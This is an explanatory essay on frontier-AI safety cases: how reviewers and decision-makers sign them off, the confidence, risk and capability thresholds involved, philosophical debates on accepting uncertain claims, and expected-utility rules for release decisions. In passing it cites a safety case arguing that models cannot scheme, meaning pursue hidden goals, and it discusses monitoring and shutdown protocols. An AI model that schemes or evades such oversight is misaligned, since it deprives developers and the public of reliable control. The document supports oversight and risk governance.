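# How safety case conclusions are reached and signed off: acceptance thresholds and decisions under uncertainty

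## What a safety case concludes and who acts on it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies prepare safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, aircraft and petrochemical sites. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on applying the method to AI, dates the first formal use of a safety case to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Firms in such industries had traditionally assured safety by following set design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that this gave firms little reason to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. A safety case requires the firm to do so, because the reviewer presumes that the system is unsafe until the firm has argued convincingly that it is safe.

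That history comes from Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, an early statement of how the method could apply to the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They divide a safety case into objectives (what "safe enough" requires), arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope (the conditions under which the case holds). They acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, and that some critics think they give false assurance, though most practitioners consider them effective.

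A safety case is an argument that a system is safe, and someone has to decide how to act on it. The evaluator might accept the conclusion once the evidence is good enough, and everyone then treats the system as safe. Or the evaluator might report how uncertain the conclusion is and leave the decision to someone who weighs what is at stake.

### A small example

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, sketched how a developer could argue that a model is too weak to add much to the danger of cyberattack. Their work supplies a compact example. The top claim, which is the conclusion of the case, is that deploying this model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Two subclaims, lower in the argument, support it:

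- The model would not make attackers who use conventional methods significantly more capable, even with no safeguards in place.
- The model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, of kinds that nobody has yet seen.

The top claim follows from these two subclaims only if every cyberattack is either conventional or novel. Such a condition is called a sideclaim. This one is true by definition, since "novel" means "not conventional", but other sideclaims in the template are open to dispute, such as the assumption that a set of test tasks resembles actual hacking.

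The evidence for the first subclaim comes from tests. Goemans and colleagues imagine a technical non-expert who wants to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer gives the model "capture the flag" exercises, which involve finding a string of text hidden in a target system, and checks whether the model could raise the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. They reason that a model that fails in the easiest scenarios is unlikely to be dangerous in harder ones. Developers can't test for attacks that nobody has imagined, so the evidence for the second subclaim consists mostly of monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case when a new threat appears, and an emergency protocol for taking the model offline.

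A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would invalidate the argument or falsify a claim. One defeater in the template is that a novel attack could cause harm before the people monitoring can notice and respond. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) took up the same cyber argument and distinguished defeaters by what they attack. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim itself is false. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the quality of the evidence, as when the monitoring logs are incomplete. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence, even if sound, does not support the claim. For example, a successful shutdown drill proves little if executives would hesitate to switch off a profitable product.

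Few of these doubts go away entirely, so assessors speak of confidence. Confidence is the assessor's probability that a claim is true, and doubt is one minus confidence, so an assessor who is 90% confident in the top claim has 10% doubt. Barrett and colleagues also use "confidence" for the probability that the argument adequately supports the claim. The two probabilities can differ, since a harmless model may have a badly argued safety case.

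### From author to sign-off

Buhl and colleagues describe a process in which the developer writes the safety case before a major decision, someone inside or outside the company reviews it, and it then goes to the people who decide. Within a company, a dedicated team might write the case, a separate team review and approve it, and senior management make the decision. Under regulation, the same body can both review the case and make the decision. A nuclear regulator, for example, must approve the safety case before it grants a licence.

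The reviewer has to check whether the subclaims, if true, imply that the system meets its objectives, and whether the evidence supports the subclaims well enough. Buhl and colleagues suggest that reviewers also rerun some of the tests. They mention that an outside group could also write a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, for the regulator to read alongside the developer's document. Barrett and colleagues explain the need for such opposition by comparing the developer to a defence lawyer, who is supposed to make the strongest case for one side and whose bias does little harm as long as a prosecutor argues the other.

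Sign-off is the recorded act by which a named person or body takes responsibility for proceeding on a safety case and takes on the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards. The record can take the form of a "sentencing statement", a term that Barrett and colleagues' 2025 paper borrows from Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, a method for building and assessing safety cases. In the 2025 paper, the evaluator uses the statement to record a judgement that the system satisfies the top claim. The evaluator's stated grounds are that they understand the system and the decision, can follow the reasoning from evidence to claim, have looked for doubts, and know what evidence would prove them wrong.

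A later paper, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), has a different person, the decision-maker, write the sentencing statement. The decision-maker also decides whether to accept the top claim and adds a Personal Understanding Statement, which includes a list of what they do not understand and whether the decision depends on each item. They may defer to experts on parts of the case if they say where they do so and why the trust is warranted. Barrett and colleagues worked through this procedure for a fictional robotics company but did not try its tests of understanding on real decision-makers, so it remains a proposal.

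An evaluator who signs a safety case vouches for a claim about the system, while a decision-maker who signs it takes responsibility for a course of action. A person can reasonably do one without the other.

An approval can also become outdated, so Buhl and colleagues want developers to update a safety case after release, at regular intervals and whenever something happens that could invalidate it, such as the discovery of a new technique for bypassing the model's safeguards. The approval covers only the system and setting described in the case's scope, so a wider release may need a new case.

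*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that a few AI developers have begun to use safety cases, but only for partial or specific risks. Even when a safety case exists, its role in the decision can be unclear. Google DeepMind published one arguing that its models were unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals of their own. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) compared the company's documents and could not determine whether the case had informed the release of Gemini 2.5 or was a piece of research.

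### Two ways to end a review

Suppose that a reviewer has finished with the cyber case and is 90% confident in the top claim.

On the acceptance view, the reviewer compares that figure, or a less formal judgement of the same kind, with a standard set in advance. If the standard is 85% and the figure meets it, the reviewer concludes that the model is "safe enough". Accepting a claim means treating it as settled in later reasoning and action, without carrying its uncertainty forward. Management can then proceed as if the model posed no unacceptable cyber risk, whether the reviewer was 86% or 99% confident.

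On the decision view, the reviewer reports the 90% and the doubts that make up the other 10%. Someone else then chooses among full release, release to a limited group, more testing, and refusal. This is decision use, in which uncertainty about a claim informs a choice among options instead of a verdict on the claim. The same 90% could lead to different choices for different systems, because a company can withdraw a model running on its own servers but not one whose files it has published for anyone to copy.

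The views differ over what the reviewer hands on and over when anyone weighs the benefits of release. Goemans and colleagues leave benefits out of the analysis because they assume that somebody outside the safety case has already taken them into account in setting the acceptable level of risk, before the review begins. For the same cyber argument, Barrett and colleagues picture an executive doing the weighing, which has not started when the review begins. The executive lists the possible actions and their consequences, puts a value on each outcome, attaches probabilities, and picks the action with the greatest expected benefit.

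A safety case can combine acceptance with decision use. In Assurance 2.0, an assessor who finds the evidence for a low-level claim weighty enough accepts the claim, treating it as true for the rest of the argument. Doubts that survive the review go on a separate list, and somebody must assess the risk they pose and explicitly agree to bear it, which is closer to decision use. Knowing only that an organisation uses thresholds is therefore not very informative; one also needs to know where in the argument it uses them and what kind they are.

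### Three kinds of threshold

The word "threshold" turns up all over this subject with three different meanings, and people often confuse them.

A confidence threshold is how sure an assessor must be of a claim before accepting it. Barrett and colleagues use 95% as a trial figure when they calculate confidence for a seven-component fragment of the cyber case. Bloomfield and Rushby, whose method they apply, give no general number for how weighty evidence must be. Barrett and colleagues presume this is because the right level depends on the system and the stakes.

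A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that people will tolerate. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, a system is unacceptable if its chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in ten million or more per year. Many industries set more than one limit, and the operator must take every reasonable measure to reduce a risk that falls between unacceptable and acceptable. Others use a comparison, such as requiring a self-driving car to be at least as safe as a human driver. Goemans and colleagues state their threshold in words, as "no unacceptable cyber risk", because they think nobody can yet reliably evaluate frontier AI against a numerical limit.

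A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which stated safeguards become mandatory. In the cyber example, the threshold is the point at which the model could raise a non-expert to the level of an apprentice. In practice, developers identify that point by a score on a set of test tasks. Developers' safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies for managing risk, rely mainly on capability thresholds. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, permits outside release only after an acceptable assessment against its capability thresholds.

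Confidence has to rise above its threshold, while risk and capability have to stay below theirs, so "the model passed the threshold" can be good news or bad. A more serious mistake is to treat a result on one threshold as a result on another. A model that scores below the apprentice line is below a capability threshold, but showing that it is also below the risk threshold takes a further argument that models of that ability cannot do intolerable harm. Buhl and colleagues insist that the safety case must supply this argument and not merely show that the developer followed its own framework. The low score also doesn't settle how confident anyone should be, because the model's true ability could be above the line if the testers did not draw it out fully.

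### A probability in the claim and confidence in the claim

Risk thresholds can contain probabilities, and confidence is also a probability, so one sentence may contain both. For example, "We are 95% confident that the chance of a catastrophe is below one in ten million per year" makes sense but is easy to misread.

Barrett and colleagues use a weather forecast to explain the difference between a claim and confidence in that claim. A forecaster predicts that tomorrow will be sunny all day. In the past, this forecaster's predictions of sun have been wrong one time in 20. If that record is a guide to the future, the forecaster can be 95% confident in the forecast. The 95% describes the forecasting process and the reasons behind it. A forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain can likewise have high or low confidence in that 30% figure.

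The comparison with weather forecasting makes the distinction clear, but it suggests that confidence figures in safety cases are better supported than they are. A forecaster can check years of past predictions against the actual weather, whereas a developer with a new model has no comparable record of earlier safety cases whose claims turned out true or false. As Barrett and colleagues acknowledge, the confidence figure will often have to come from expert judgement.

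A developer can to some extent trade one probability against the other. It can claim that the model poses no cyber risk at all, which is a strong claim that few assessors would hold with much confidence. Or it can claim that the probability of losses above a certain sum is no more than some stated percentage, which is weaker and easier to support. Barrett and colleagues write the overall belief that the deployed system will be safe as a function of both quantities,

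P(deployed system is safe) = f(P_c, P_conf),

where P_c is the probability of safety that the claim itself asserts and P_conf is the confidence in the argument for the claim. They leave the form of f open. Neither quantity, on its own, tells a decision-maker how bad things might be if the claim is false. For the sentence about catastrophe above, the 5% of doubt covers a true risk slightly over one in ten million and also a true risk thousands of times greater.

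### What a yes-or-no claim hides

The top claim in the cyber example can only be true or false. Goemans and colleagues concede in their conclusion that claims in this form imply they are 100% true once supported, although a developer would actually hold them with varying confidence. They suggest further research on attaching a probability to each claim.

The same approval note can follow from two different kinds of review. Suppose two companies each release a model with the note "no unacceptable cyber risk: approved". At the first, a reviewer judged that the evidence met the company's standard, and management treated the question as closed. At the second, the reviewer reported 90% confidence and a worry about slow detection of novel attacks, and management compared four options before choosing full release. An outsider could not tell from the note how confident the reviewer was, whether anyone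 had considered a limited release, or who decided that the benefits were worth the remaining doubt. The word "unacceptable" adds to the difficulty because it looks like a plain description of the model but depends on a risk threshold, which in turn reflects somebody's judgement about benefits.

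## Philosophical arguments about accepting a conclusion

In the 1950s philosophers of science debated whether a scientist with strong but inconclusive evidence for a hypothesis should accept it or only state how probable it is. The answer mattered to them because of the value-free ideal, the view that moral and political values should play no part in judging whether evidence supports a claim. Safety reviewers face much the same choice. If accepting a claim requires a moral judgement, then a reviewer who accepts the top claim of a safety case is making one as well as reporting on the evidence.

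### Rudner's argument

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the argument that most later writers start from. It has three premises:

1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong is "strong enough" depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.

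Rudner concludes that scientists make value judgements as part of their job. For example, he argues that someone checking that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient should demand more confidence than someone checking a batch of belt buckles for defects. The same holds for statistical tests. A statistician who tests at the 5% level accepts a one-in-20 chance of declaring an effect when there is none, and Rudner quotes a textbook passage saying that the usual levels have no rigid theoretical justification. He also wonders how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they ever asked themselves the question in those terms.

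Philosophers now call the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one "inductive risk", a phrase that *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* credits to Carl Hempel. The argument also applies to safety reviews. A reviewer who demands 95% confidence both for a customer-service chatbot and for a model that might help attackers treats mistakes about the two systems as equally bad, whether or not the reviewer thought about it.

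Philosophers have disputed all three premises. Richard Jeffrey denied that scientists should accept hypotheses at all. Much later, Gregor Betz proposed that scientists accept only claims hedged so carefully that hardly any doubt remains. Isaac Levi denied that the standard of evidence has to depend on the moral consequences of error.

### Jeffrey's reply

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed with Rudner that acceptance would require value judgements and drew the opposite lesson. His argument runs as follows:

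1. Whether it is wise to accept a hypothesis depends on what people will do as a result.
2. People use the same hypothesis in decisions with very different stakes.
3. A single verdict therefore cannot be right for all of those decisions.

Jeffrey argues that scientists who want to do good should supply probabilities and leave each user to decide. He imagines a batch of polio vaccine that tests suggest is free of live virus. The evidence might be good enough for a vet who wants to inoculate a pet monkey but not for a doctor who wants to inoculate a child. If the scientist accepts that the batch is free of live virus, the doctor is badly served, but applying the doctor's stricter standard to everyone would be wrong for the vet. If the scientist gives them a probability instead, each can make the right choice.

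Jeffrey also denied that acting on a hypothesis means accepting it. Suppose a skater thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, and would enjoy skating as much as he would dislike a soaking. He should try the ice, but he need not consider the question of whether it is sound settled.

The premise that one hypothesis serves many decisions is weaker for a safety case than for pure science. Jeffrey concedes that in industrial quality control the context often makes clear what action is in view, and a safety case likewise concerns a stated use in a stated setting. He also allows that a scientist could decide separately whether a hypothesis is acceptable for each use, which is nearly what a reviewer does when judging one release of one model. The premise is stronger when a claim bears on several decisions. A reviewer might be confident enough to approve a limited release but not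 to approve publishing the model's files, and developers may want to reuse a subclaim about a model's abilities in a later case with higher stakes.

A more serious problem is how to justify the probabilities. Jeffrey admits that his view needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence confers probability, and that such a theory would be hard to use in practice. He also admits that scientists don't present their results this way, since books on electrodynamics list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving a degree of confirmation. He reports that the most influential statisticians of his day thought that in many cases nobody could justify any numerical probability. One of them, Abraham Wald, proposed choosing the rule whose worst-case risk is smallest, which requires no prior probabilities. Jeffrey considers this sometimes appropriate but too pessimistic as a general policy, and notes that the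 rule still picks the best hypothesis only for one particular decision. For a new AI model, with no record of earlier cases to draw on, the worry about unjustified probabilities is at least as strong as it was in 1956.

### Is "97% confident" itself a conclusion?

A safety reviewer who takes Jeffrey's advice might report 97% confidence that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, instead of giving a verdict. Rudner had anticipated this move, arguing that to determine that the probability is 97% is to accept the hypothesis that it is 97%. If accepting hypotheses requires value judgements, then reporting probabilities does too, and the reviewer has not avoided them.

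Jeffrey answered that scientists should no more accept hypotheses about probabilities than any other hypotheses. A person can have 97% confidence in something without first concluding that 97% is the correct figure. Heather Douglas, whose *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* is part of the modern revival of Rudner's conclusion, finds this answer unsatisfactory. According to *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, she thinks a reviewer who never accepts anything would need a probability for the probability, then another for that, and so on without end.

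MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, has a reply to the regress: uncertainty about a probability folds back into the probability. For example, a reviewer may think there is an 80% chance that the right figure is 99% and a 20% chance that it is 89%. The overall figure is

0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.89 = 0.97.

The reviewer can report 97% without accepting either figure. However, this seems only to stop the regress, because folding the uncertainty into one figure discards information that a decision-maker may want. One reviewer at 97% might drop to 60% after a single bad test, while another would barely move. MacGillivray proposes that assessors also say how far they expect new data to change their figure, which a decision-maker would need to know when choosing between release and another month of testing.

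Douglas has a further objection that does not depend on the regress. Scientists make many choices before they arrive at any probability, and these carry inductive risk too. Her main example is research on whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer in rats. Pathologists examine slides of liver tissue, some of which are borderline. Counting every borderline slide as cancerous makes dioxins look more dangerous and leads to stricter regulation, while counting every one as harmless means the public bears the risk. The researchers must also choose between a model in which small doses do no harm and one in which harm rises in proportion to dose from zero.

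The safety reviewer faces choices of this kind. For example, graders have to decide whether a model passed a hacking exercise if it nearly completed it or needed a hint. Suppose that confidence in the conclusion is 97% if the doubtful attempts count as failures and 90% if they count as successes. If a report gives only the 97% figure, readers can't see that it depends on a decision about which error to risk.

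A reviewer can expose some of these hidden choices. *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* recommends working out the result with all the borderline cases counted one way, then the other. MacGillivray similarly wants analysts to use several models, vary the uncertain inputs, and use the spread of results in a formal decision analysis. A reviewer who follows this advice would report, for example, "90% to 97%, depending on how one grades the partial successes". Some choices will remain hidden, because nobody can vary every assumption. Rudner's answer therefore partly succeeds, because a reported probability can contain value judgements. But his answer does not show that the reviewer might as well have accepted the top claim, since a range with its assumptions stated leaves far more of the judgement to the reader than "approved" does.

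### Accepting only hedged claims

Betz proposes that scientists still accept claims, but first weaken uncertain ones, by adding conditions or making them less precise, until they are beyond reasonable doubt. The moral consequences of error then have almost no bearing on whether to accept the claim. Betz's model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which advises its authors to give, for example, an order of magnitude when the evidence does not support a precise range. This approach does not require a probability, which is an advantage over Jeffrey's scheme when nobody can justify one.

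Under this proposal, a reviewer would replace "97% confident that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk" with something like "if these exercises resemble real attacks, the model does not bring a non-expert up to apprentice level". This turns the doubtful assumption, which the cyber template treats as a sideclaim, into an explicit condition. The reviewer can accept the whole conditional with little risk of error, and the decision-maker can see which assumption the conclusion depends on.

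Someone still has to judge whether the condition holds. If the decision-maker lacks the expertise, the question goes back to the reviewer, who is again uncertain. Hedging can also leave a statement too weak to use, since a reviewer who hedges everything avoids error but tells management little about whether to release the model. *The scope of inductive risk* (Magnus, 2021) argues that everyone who announces a judgement faces this tradeoff between wanting to believe true things and wanting to avoid false ones, and that the theory of knowledge cannot determine how to weigh the two.

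Critics have also questioned whether advisers are free to hedge as they like. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a reply to Betz, argues that even the IPCC has to "translate" claims. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's original argument was flawed, and rebuilds it on the form in which scientists must communicate their results. If a company's review form offers only "low", "moderate" and "high" risk, a reviewer whose view falls between two of them has to pick one, and it is hard to see how to do so without asking which mistake would be worse. The company could reduce the number of such choices, though not eliminate them, by leaving room on the form for a range and a list of conditions.

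### Levi's defence of acceptance

Levi thought that both Rudner and Jeffrey had given up too much. In *Must the scientist make value judgements?* (1984), a reprint of an article from 1960, he defends the idea that scientists can and should accept hypotheses without bringing in their moral values. One can set out his argument like this:

1. A person can accept a hypothesis without any practical objective, so accepting it is different from deciding to act on it.
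2. Inquiry has aims of its own, and these can justify a standard of evidence.
3. A scientist committed to such a standard needs no further value judgement to apply it.

If accepting a hypothesis is separate from acting on it, the moral consequences of acting on a false hypothesis belong to the decision to act. Levi's 1962 follow-up, *On the Seriousness of Mistakes*, examines the contrary view, from statistics, that accepting a claim is simply acting on it in pursuit of some objective.

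He later turned the aims of inquiry into a formal rule, which Seidenfeld, in *A retrospective on Isaac Levi*, explains. An inquirer has a question with k possible answers, of which exactly one is true, and a probability P for each. The inquirer may accept one answer or a looser statement, A, that the truth is among several. Accepting A has a value that combines truth and information:

value of A = w × (1 if A is true, 0 if false) + (1 − w) × (fraction of the k answers that A excludes).

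Levi requires that any true statement be worth more than any false one, so w must be at least one half. Leaving an answer h in the statement adds w × P(h) to its expected value, because A is more likely to be true, and subtracts (1 − w)/k, because A is less informative. The inquirer should therefore exclude h when

P(h) < b/k, where b = (1 − w)/w.

Levi's index of boldness, b, runs from 0 to 1. At b = 0, the inquirer never excludes anything and so always suspends judgement.

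If the 97% reviewer applies this rule to two possible answers, "safe" (97%) and "unsafe" (3%), then k is 2, and the reviewer accepts "safe" when 0.03 is less than b/2, which requires a boldness above 0.06. If the reviewer instead divides "unsafe" into three specific dangers with a probability of 1% each, then k is 4, and the reviewer excludes all three dangers when 0.01 is less than b/4, which requires a boldness above 0.04. A reviewer with a boldness of 0.05 would therefore suspend judgement on the first version of the question and accept "safe" on the second, even though the evidence and the total doubt are the same. Levi answers that the question at issue determines how finely to divide the possibilities, but in a safety review the developer often drafts the list of dangers.

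Seidenfeld points out that a high probability is neither necessary nor sufficient for acceptance under this rule. If four answers have probabilities of 28%, 24%, 24% and 24%, an inquirer of maximum boldness accepts the 28% answer. That may be a sensible risk for a researcher who wants a hypothesis to build on and can drop it later. Nobody should release a dangerous product on that basis, but Levi separates acceptance from action, so accepting the answer does not commit anyone to acting on it.

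Audi (1982), in *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance*, uses Rudner's example to make it plausible that accepting a hypothesis is separate from acting on it. A scientist may accept that a drug is not toxic, believe that the evidence only just warrants this, and oppose the drug's general use until it is tested further. The same scientist might take the drug in a life-or-death emergency. Audi grants that setting a standard of evidence involves evaluation, but finds nothing in Rudner to show that the evaluation must be moral or that scientists must repeat it for each hypothesis.

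*Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?* (2025), by Uygun Tunç and Tunç, extends this argument. They accept that scientific conclusions can always be wrong, but deny that this creates any need for moral values in judging evidence. They argue that social values cannot settle a question the evidence leaves open, and may close the debate too early. A statistical threshold, they add, helps a scientist decide whether the data contain a real effect, but accepting a scientific claim takes corroboration by several methods to rule out other explanations.

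These are good reasons for reviewers to set aside their moral views when judging whether a model can complete a set of hacking exercises. They apply less well to the top claim, because no purely scientific standard could settle what counts as "unacceptable". Scientists can also leave a disagreement open until better evidence arrives, but a company with a release date has to make a decision, even if it decides to wait.

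### Treating a claim as settled in order to plan

So far acceptance has meant a conclusion about what is true, but in 1992 the philosophers Michael Bratman and L. Jonathan Cohen each described it as a practical stance. For Cohen, to accept a claim is to adopt a policy of using it as a premise, whether or not one feels that it is true. A defence lawyer can accept a client's innocence for a trial without believing in it. Bratman held that what a person reasonably takes for granted can change with context while their beliefs stay the same. In his example, someone thinks a chair and a tall ladder are equally likely to be sound, and would bet on each at the same odds, but he sits on the chair without thinking about it and checks the ladder before climbing it.

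This account gives the best argument for thresholds. People have limited time and attention, and they can't plan if every premise stays open. Staff who design an emergency shutdown need to know which attacks to prepare for, and they can't track a separate probability for every claim in a large safety case at each step of their work. They also have to coordinate with others, which is easier when everyone accepts the same premises. Magnus adds that nobody could weigh the consequences of error for every belief, even in principle. A person would have to form beliefs about those consequences, then weigh the consequences of error in those beliefs, and so on forever, so at some point people have to rely on rules and habits.

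As Seidenfeld describes Levi's account, a person who accepts a claim no longer counts its falsehood as a serious possibility in any decision. The person can still reopen the claim for good reason, such as when a respected colleague holds the opposite view.

This defence also has limits. The chair and the ladder differ only in how much harm a mistake would do, so a standard for what to take for granted has to follow the stakes, as Rudner said. A subclaim that was safe to assume when only staff could use a model may not be safe to assume once the public can. A person who accepts many highly probable claims can also end up committed to a combination that is almost certainly false, as in the lottery and preface paradoxes. Above all, the argument from limited time is strongest for the hundreds of small claims low in a safety case and much weaker for the top claim, where senior people have one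 decision to make and good reason to spend time on it.

### Who sets the threshold

Rudner's argument, if it succeeds, shows that somebody must judge how bad a mistake would be, but not that the evaluator must do so. The person accountable for the decision can set the confidence threshold in advance, and the evaluator can then check whether the evidence meets it. This division of roles answers a common complaint against Rudner, reported by MacGillivray, that scientists have no special authority or expertise in moral questions and do not represent the public. MacGillivray adds that institutions, unlike individual analysts, have in principle the time, authority and resources to weigh the consequences of error explicitly, and that regulators in many places already set rules for how analysts should treat uncertain evidence.

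On Jeffrey's view, the evaluator needs no threshold, because how the decision-maker values the outcomes implies a break-even level of confidence for each option. Betz would have the evaluator apply the same demanding standard to every claim and leave the decision-maker to do all the weighing of stakes. Levi lets the evaluator use the standards of the discipline, but the evaluator's acceptance then does not authorize anyone to proceed.

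MacGillivray's own defence of value-neutral risk assessment is closest to Jeffrey's position. He thinks Rudner's followers have modelled risk assessment on the statistical test, which ends in accept or reject. In his view, assessors mostly estimate how large a risk is and what would follow from each available action, and values should enter afterwards, openly, in an analysis of the decision. Carrier's *What Does Good Science‑Based Advice to Politics Look Like?* (2021) suggests a way to do this when people disagree about values. Advisers state the values as separate premises, without endorsing them, and work out several policy packages that serve different goals. A safety reviewer could similarly describe what the evidence supports for a company that prioritises early access and for one that prioritises avoiding any serious incident.

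*Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal* (2023) argues that this division of labour is a façade, in which assessors and policymakers pretend that only policymakers consider consequences. But experts can nearly always make a reasonable technical case for another method or another reading of the data, so an interested party with enough money can usually find a qualified expert to support the conclusion it wants. This is a clear danger when a developer pays for the review of its own model, because even if it cannot change the threshold, it may still be able to choose the reviewer, the tests and the grading rules.

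The objection is a reason not to trust a confidence figure that the evaluator reports without explanation. It does not show that the evaluator should also decide how much risk to take, since that would give the same expert more power and make it harder for the public to see how the expert used it. If the decision-maker sets the threshold, the evaluator still has to disclose the choices behind the reported confidence, and someone independent of the developer should be able to challenge those choices.

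A threshold can also stay in use after people have forgotten the value choices behind it. Magnus calls this "value inertia", a term he takes from Per Wikman-Svahn. He gives the example of a hospital technician who follows standard procedures for blood tests without knowing what balance of errors they were designed to strike. The result reflects the values of whoever designed the procedures, perhaps decades earlier. If a company copied Barrett and colleagues' trial figure of 95% into its release policy, nobody would have chosen that confidence threshold with the company's models, or the harm they could do, in mind.

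## Expected-utility methods for the release decision

Jeffrey wanted evaluators to report probabilities and leave decision-makers to weigh the consequences. The standard way to weigh them is by expected utility. For each option, the decision-maker multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results, then picks the option with the highest total. Reviewers can also use this method to work out what stakes would justify a given confidence threshold, and therefore when relying on that threshold will lead to the right decision.

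### The break-even rule

Suppose a company can either release a model or withhold it, and that withholding is worth 0. Release gains B if the top claim of the safety case is true and loses H if it is false. If q is the doubt about the claim, the expected value of release is

(1 − q) × B − q × H.

Release beats withholding when this is above zero, which happens when

q < B/(B + H).

Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient who may be ill. *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds* (Kohn, 2009) gives the break-even probability of disease as the loss from treating a healthy patient, divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from leaving a sick patient untreated.

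An example with invented numbers shows how strict the rule can be. Say that releasing the model in the cyber case gains 1 unit if it poses no unacceptable cyber risk and loses 999 units if it does. The break-even doubt is 1/(1 + 999), or 0.1%. A reviewer who is 99% confident has ten times too much doubt, and the expected value of full release is

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 999 = −9.0.

The company might also release the model only to a small group of vetted users. Say that this gains 0.3 if the claim is true and loses 10 if it is false. At 1% doubt it is worth 0.99 × 0.3 − 0.01 × 10 = +0.197, so it beats both full release and withholding. The best choice changes with the doubt:

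| Option | 0.05% doubt | 1% doubt | 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | +0.500 | −9.0 | −49.0 |
| Limited release | +0.295 | +0.197 | −0.215 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The option of limited release also makes the standard for full release stricter. Full release is better than withholding the model when doubt is below 0.1%, but it is better than limited release only when doubt is below about 0.07%. Limited release is best between about 0.07% and 2.9%, and above that the company should withhold the model. A reviewer who asks only whether the case is good enough for full release will miss the range where limited release is best.

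A claim can be false in many ways, some far worse than others, so the single figure for H has to be an average of the losses, weighted by how likely each one is. The example assumes that nothing bad happens if the company withholds the model, which may be wrong if a competitor is about to release a similar one.

### A threshold fits one set of stakes

A company that adopts a confidence threshold has in effect chosen a ratio of harm to benefit. A threshold of 95%, the trial figure that Barrett and colleagues used, is right when the harm from a wrong release would be 19 times the benefit of a right one. A threshold of 99% fits a ratio of 99, and a threshold of 99.9% fits a ratio of 999. If a company repeatedly makes the same kind of decision, with the same stakes and only two options, it can work out the threshold once and make the same choices as if it calculated the expected utility every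 time.

Reusing an accepted claim can lead to a bad release decision when the stakes are higher. Suppose a reviewer assesses the model for a low-stakes use, where release still gains 1 but a mistake would lose only 19. The reviewer has 1% doubt, well below the 5% allowed, and accepts the claim. The expected utility of release is 0.99 − 0.19 = +0.80. A year later another team wants to release the model to the public, where a mistake would lose 999. The team finds the claim marked "accepted" and treats it as settled, although with the same 1% doubt the expected utility of this release is 0.99 − 9.99 = −9.0.

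The mistake was dropping the 1% doubt from the record, and neither the evidence nor the first reviewer was at fault. The doubt didn't matter at the lower stakes but was decisive when the stakes were higher. Rudner had argued that the standard of evidence should rise with how serious an error would be, and the break-even rule gives the size of the increase. A company that wants to keep the convenience of acceptance could record, next to the verdict, the confidence figure and the stakes for which the reviewer accepted the claim.

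### More evidence, and the option to wait

The company could look for more evidence before deciding, instead of acting on 1% doubt. No evidence could be worth more than the value of perfect information, which is what the company would gain from a test that showed for certain whether the claim was true. With such a test, the company would release the model fully if the claim was true and withhold it otherwise. Since the claim has a 99% chance of being true, that is worth 0.99 on average. Without the test, the company's best option is limited release, worth 0.197. The company should therefore give up at most 0.99 − 0.197 = 0.793 for any test, including what it loses through delay.

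Real tests are worth less, and how much less depends largely on how often they miss a danger. Suppose a test catches 90% of dangerous models and raises a false alarm for 10% of safe ones. A pass would cut the doubt from 1% to 0.11%, which is still too much for full release. The company would choose limited release after a pass and withhold the model after a fail, and the test would be worth 0.06. If the test caught 99% of dangerous models with the same false-alarm rate, a pass would cut the doubt to 0.011%, making full release the best choice. The test would then be worth 0.594, about ten times as much. A test that caught half of dangerous models and raised a false alarm for 40% of safe ones would be worth nothing, because the company would choose limited release whatever the result.

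Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, used this reasoning to set two thresholds for doctors on the probability of disease. A doctor should withhold treatment without testing below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test only in between. The same calculation works for a release decision. Suppose that full release and withholding are the only options, and that the test that catches 99% of dangerous models costs 0.05. The company should release the model untested if its doubt is below 0.015%, withhold it untested if its doubt is above 7.8%, and run the test otherwise. A single pass mark for confidence leaves out this middle range, in which the company should test before deciding.

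Waiting has a further value when one choice is irreversible, such as publishing a model's files. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) describes Arrow and Fisher's 1974 analysis of this problem for wilderness development. A society that preserves land can still develop it later if preservation turns out to have little benefit, but it cannot undo development, so the early decision should lean towards preservation. Economists call the benefit of keeping the choice open "quasi-option value", and Kaivanto counts its loss as one of the downsides of wrongly allowing a harmful product. Later work by Gollier and colleagues found that greater scientific uncertainty can justify stricter early limits, under certain assumptions about people's attitudes to risk or about the risks themselves.

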